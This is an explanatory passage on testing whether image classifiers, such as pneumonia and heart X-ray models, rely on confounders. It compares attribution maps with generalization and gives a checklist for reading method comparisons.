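On the pneumonia benchmark, ActDiff has the highest AUC but a slightly worse map than ERM, while GradMask has the best map but an AUC at chance. On the heart benchmark, shuffling has the highest AUC and one of the worst maps. When the hospital did not predict the label, GradMask improved the heart maps from 0.48 to 0.55 but raised AUC by only 0.01.

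Maps and generalization did improve together on a synthetic dataset, where the network had to tell one cross from two and a box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. The confounder's location may explain the difference. A mask can separate a box from the crosses, but differences between hospitals or X-ray views can affect the whole image, including the marked region. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to one part of the image. They also caution that they used small samples and large shifts.

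### Tests that change the input

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a confounder is to change the confounder and see whether the prediction changes. The table lists three such tests and how each can mislead.

| Test images | Expected if the network ignores the confounder | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder only | accuracy at chance | A network may use a cue on an otherwise empty image but not when an object is present. |
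| Object only | about the same accuracy as on ordinary images | An empty background may confuse a network that has never seen one. |
| Confounder assigned at random | the same accuracy for every confounder | Accuracy can also rise because the network recognises objects better. |

Random reassignment is the closest to ordinary use, because every image still has an object and a confounder. However, a network can gain accuracy on it just by becoming better at recognising objects, and may still rely on the confounder. The tester can address this by giving the same object several different confounders and counting how often the answer changes. The patch-removal test on skin lesions works similarly.

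Viviano and colleagues reversed the confounder in their test. Compared with randomizing it, this lowers the score of a network that follows the training pattern, but it can raise the score of one that has learned the opposite rule. With two classes, a network that always picks the class not paired with the background in training scores 100% when every background is mismatched and 50% when backgrounds are random.

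### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Which images did the researchers use to choose λ, the number of copies and the final model? If they used the test images, a lead of a point or two means little.
- How many settings did each method get, and does the running time include the search?
- Is the gap between methods large compared with the spread between runs?
- Do the test images remove the confounder, randomize it or reverse it?
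- Did any method train on the attribution map that grades it, or on images that look like the test images?
- If only the maps improved, did anyone change the confounder and check whether the answers changed?
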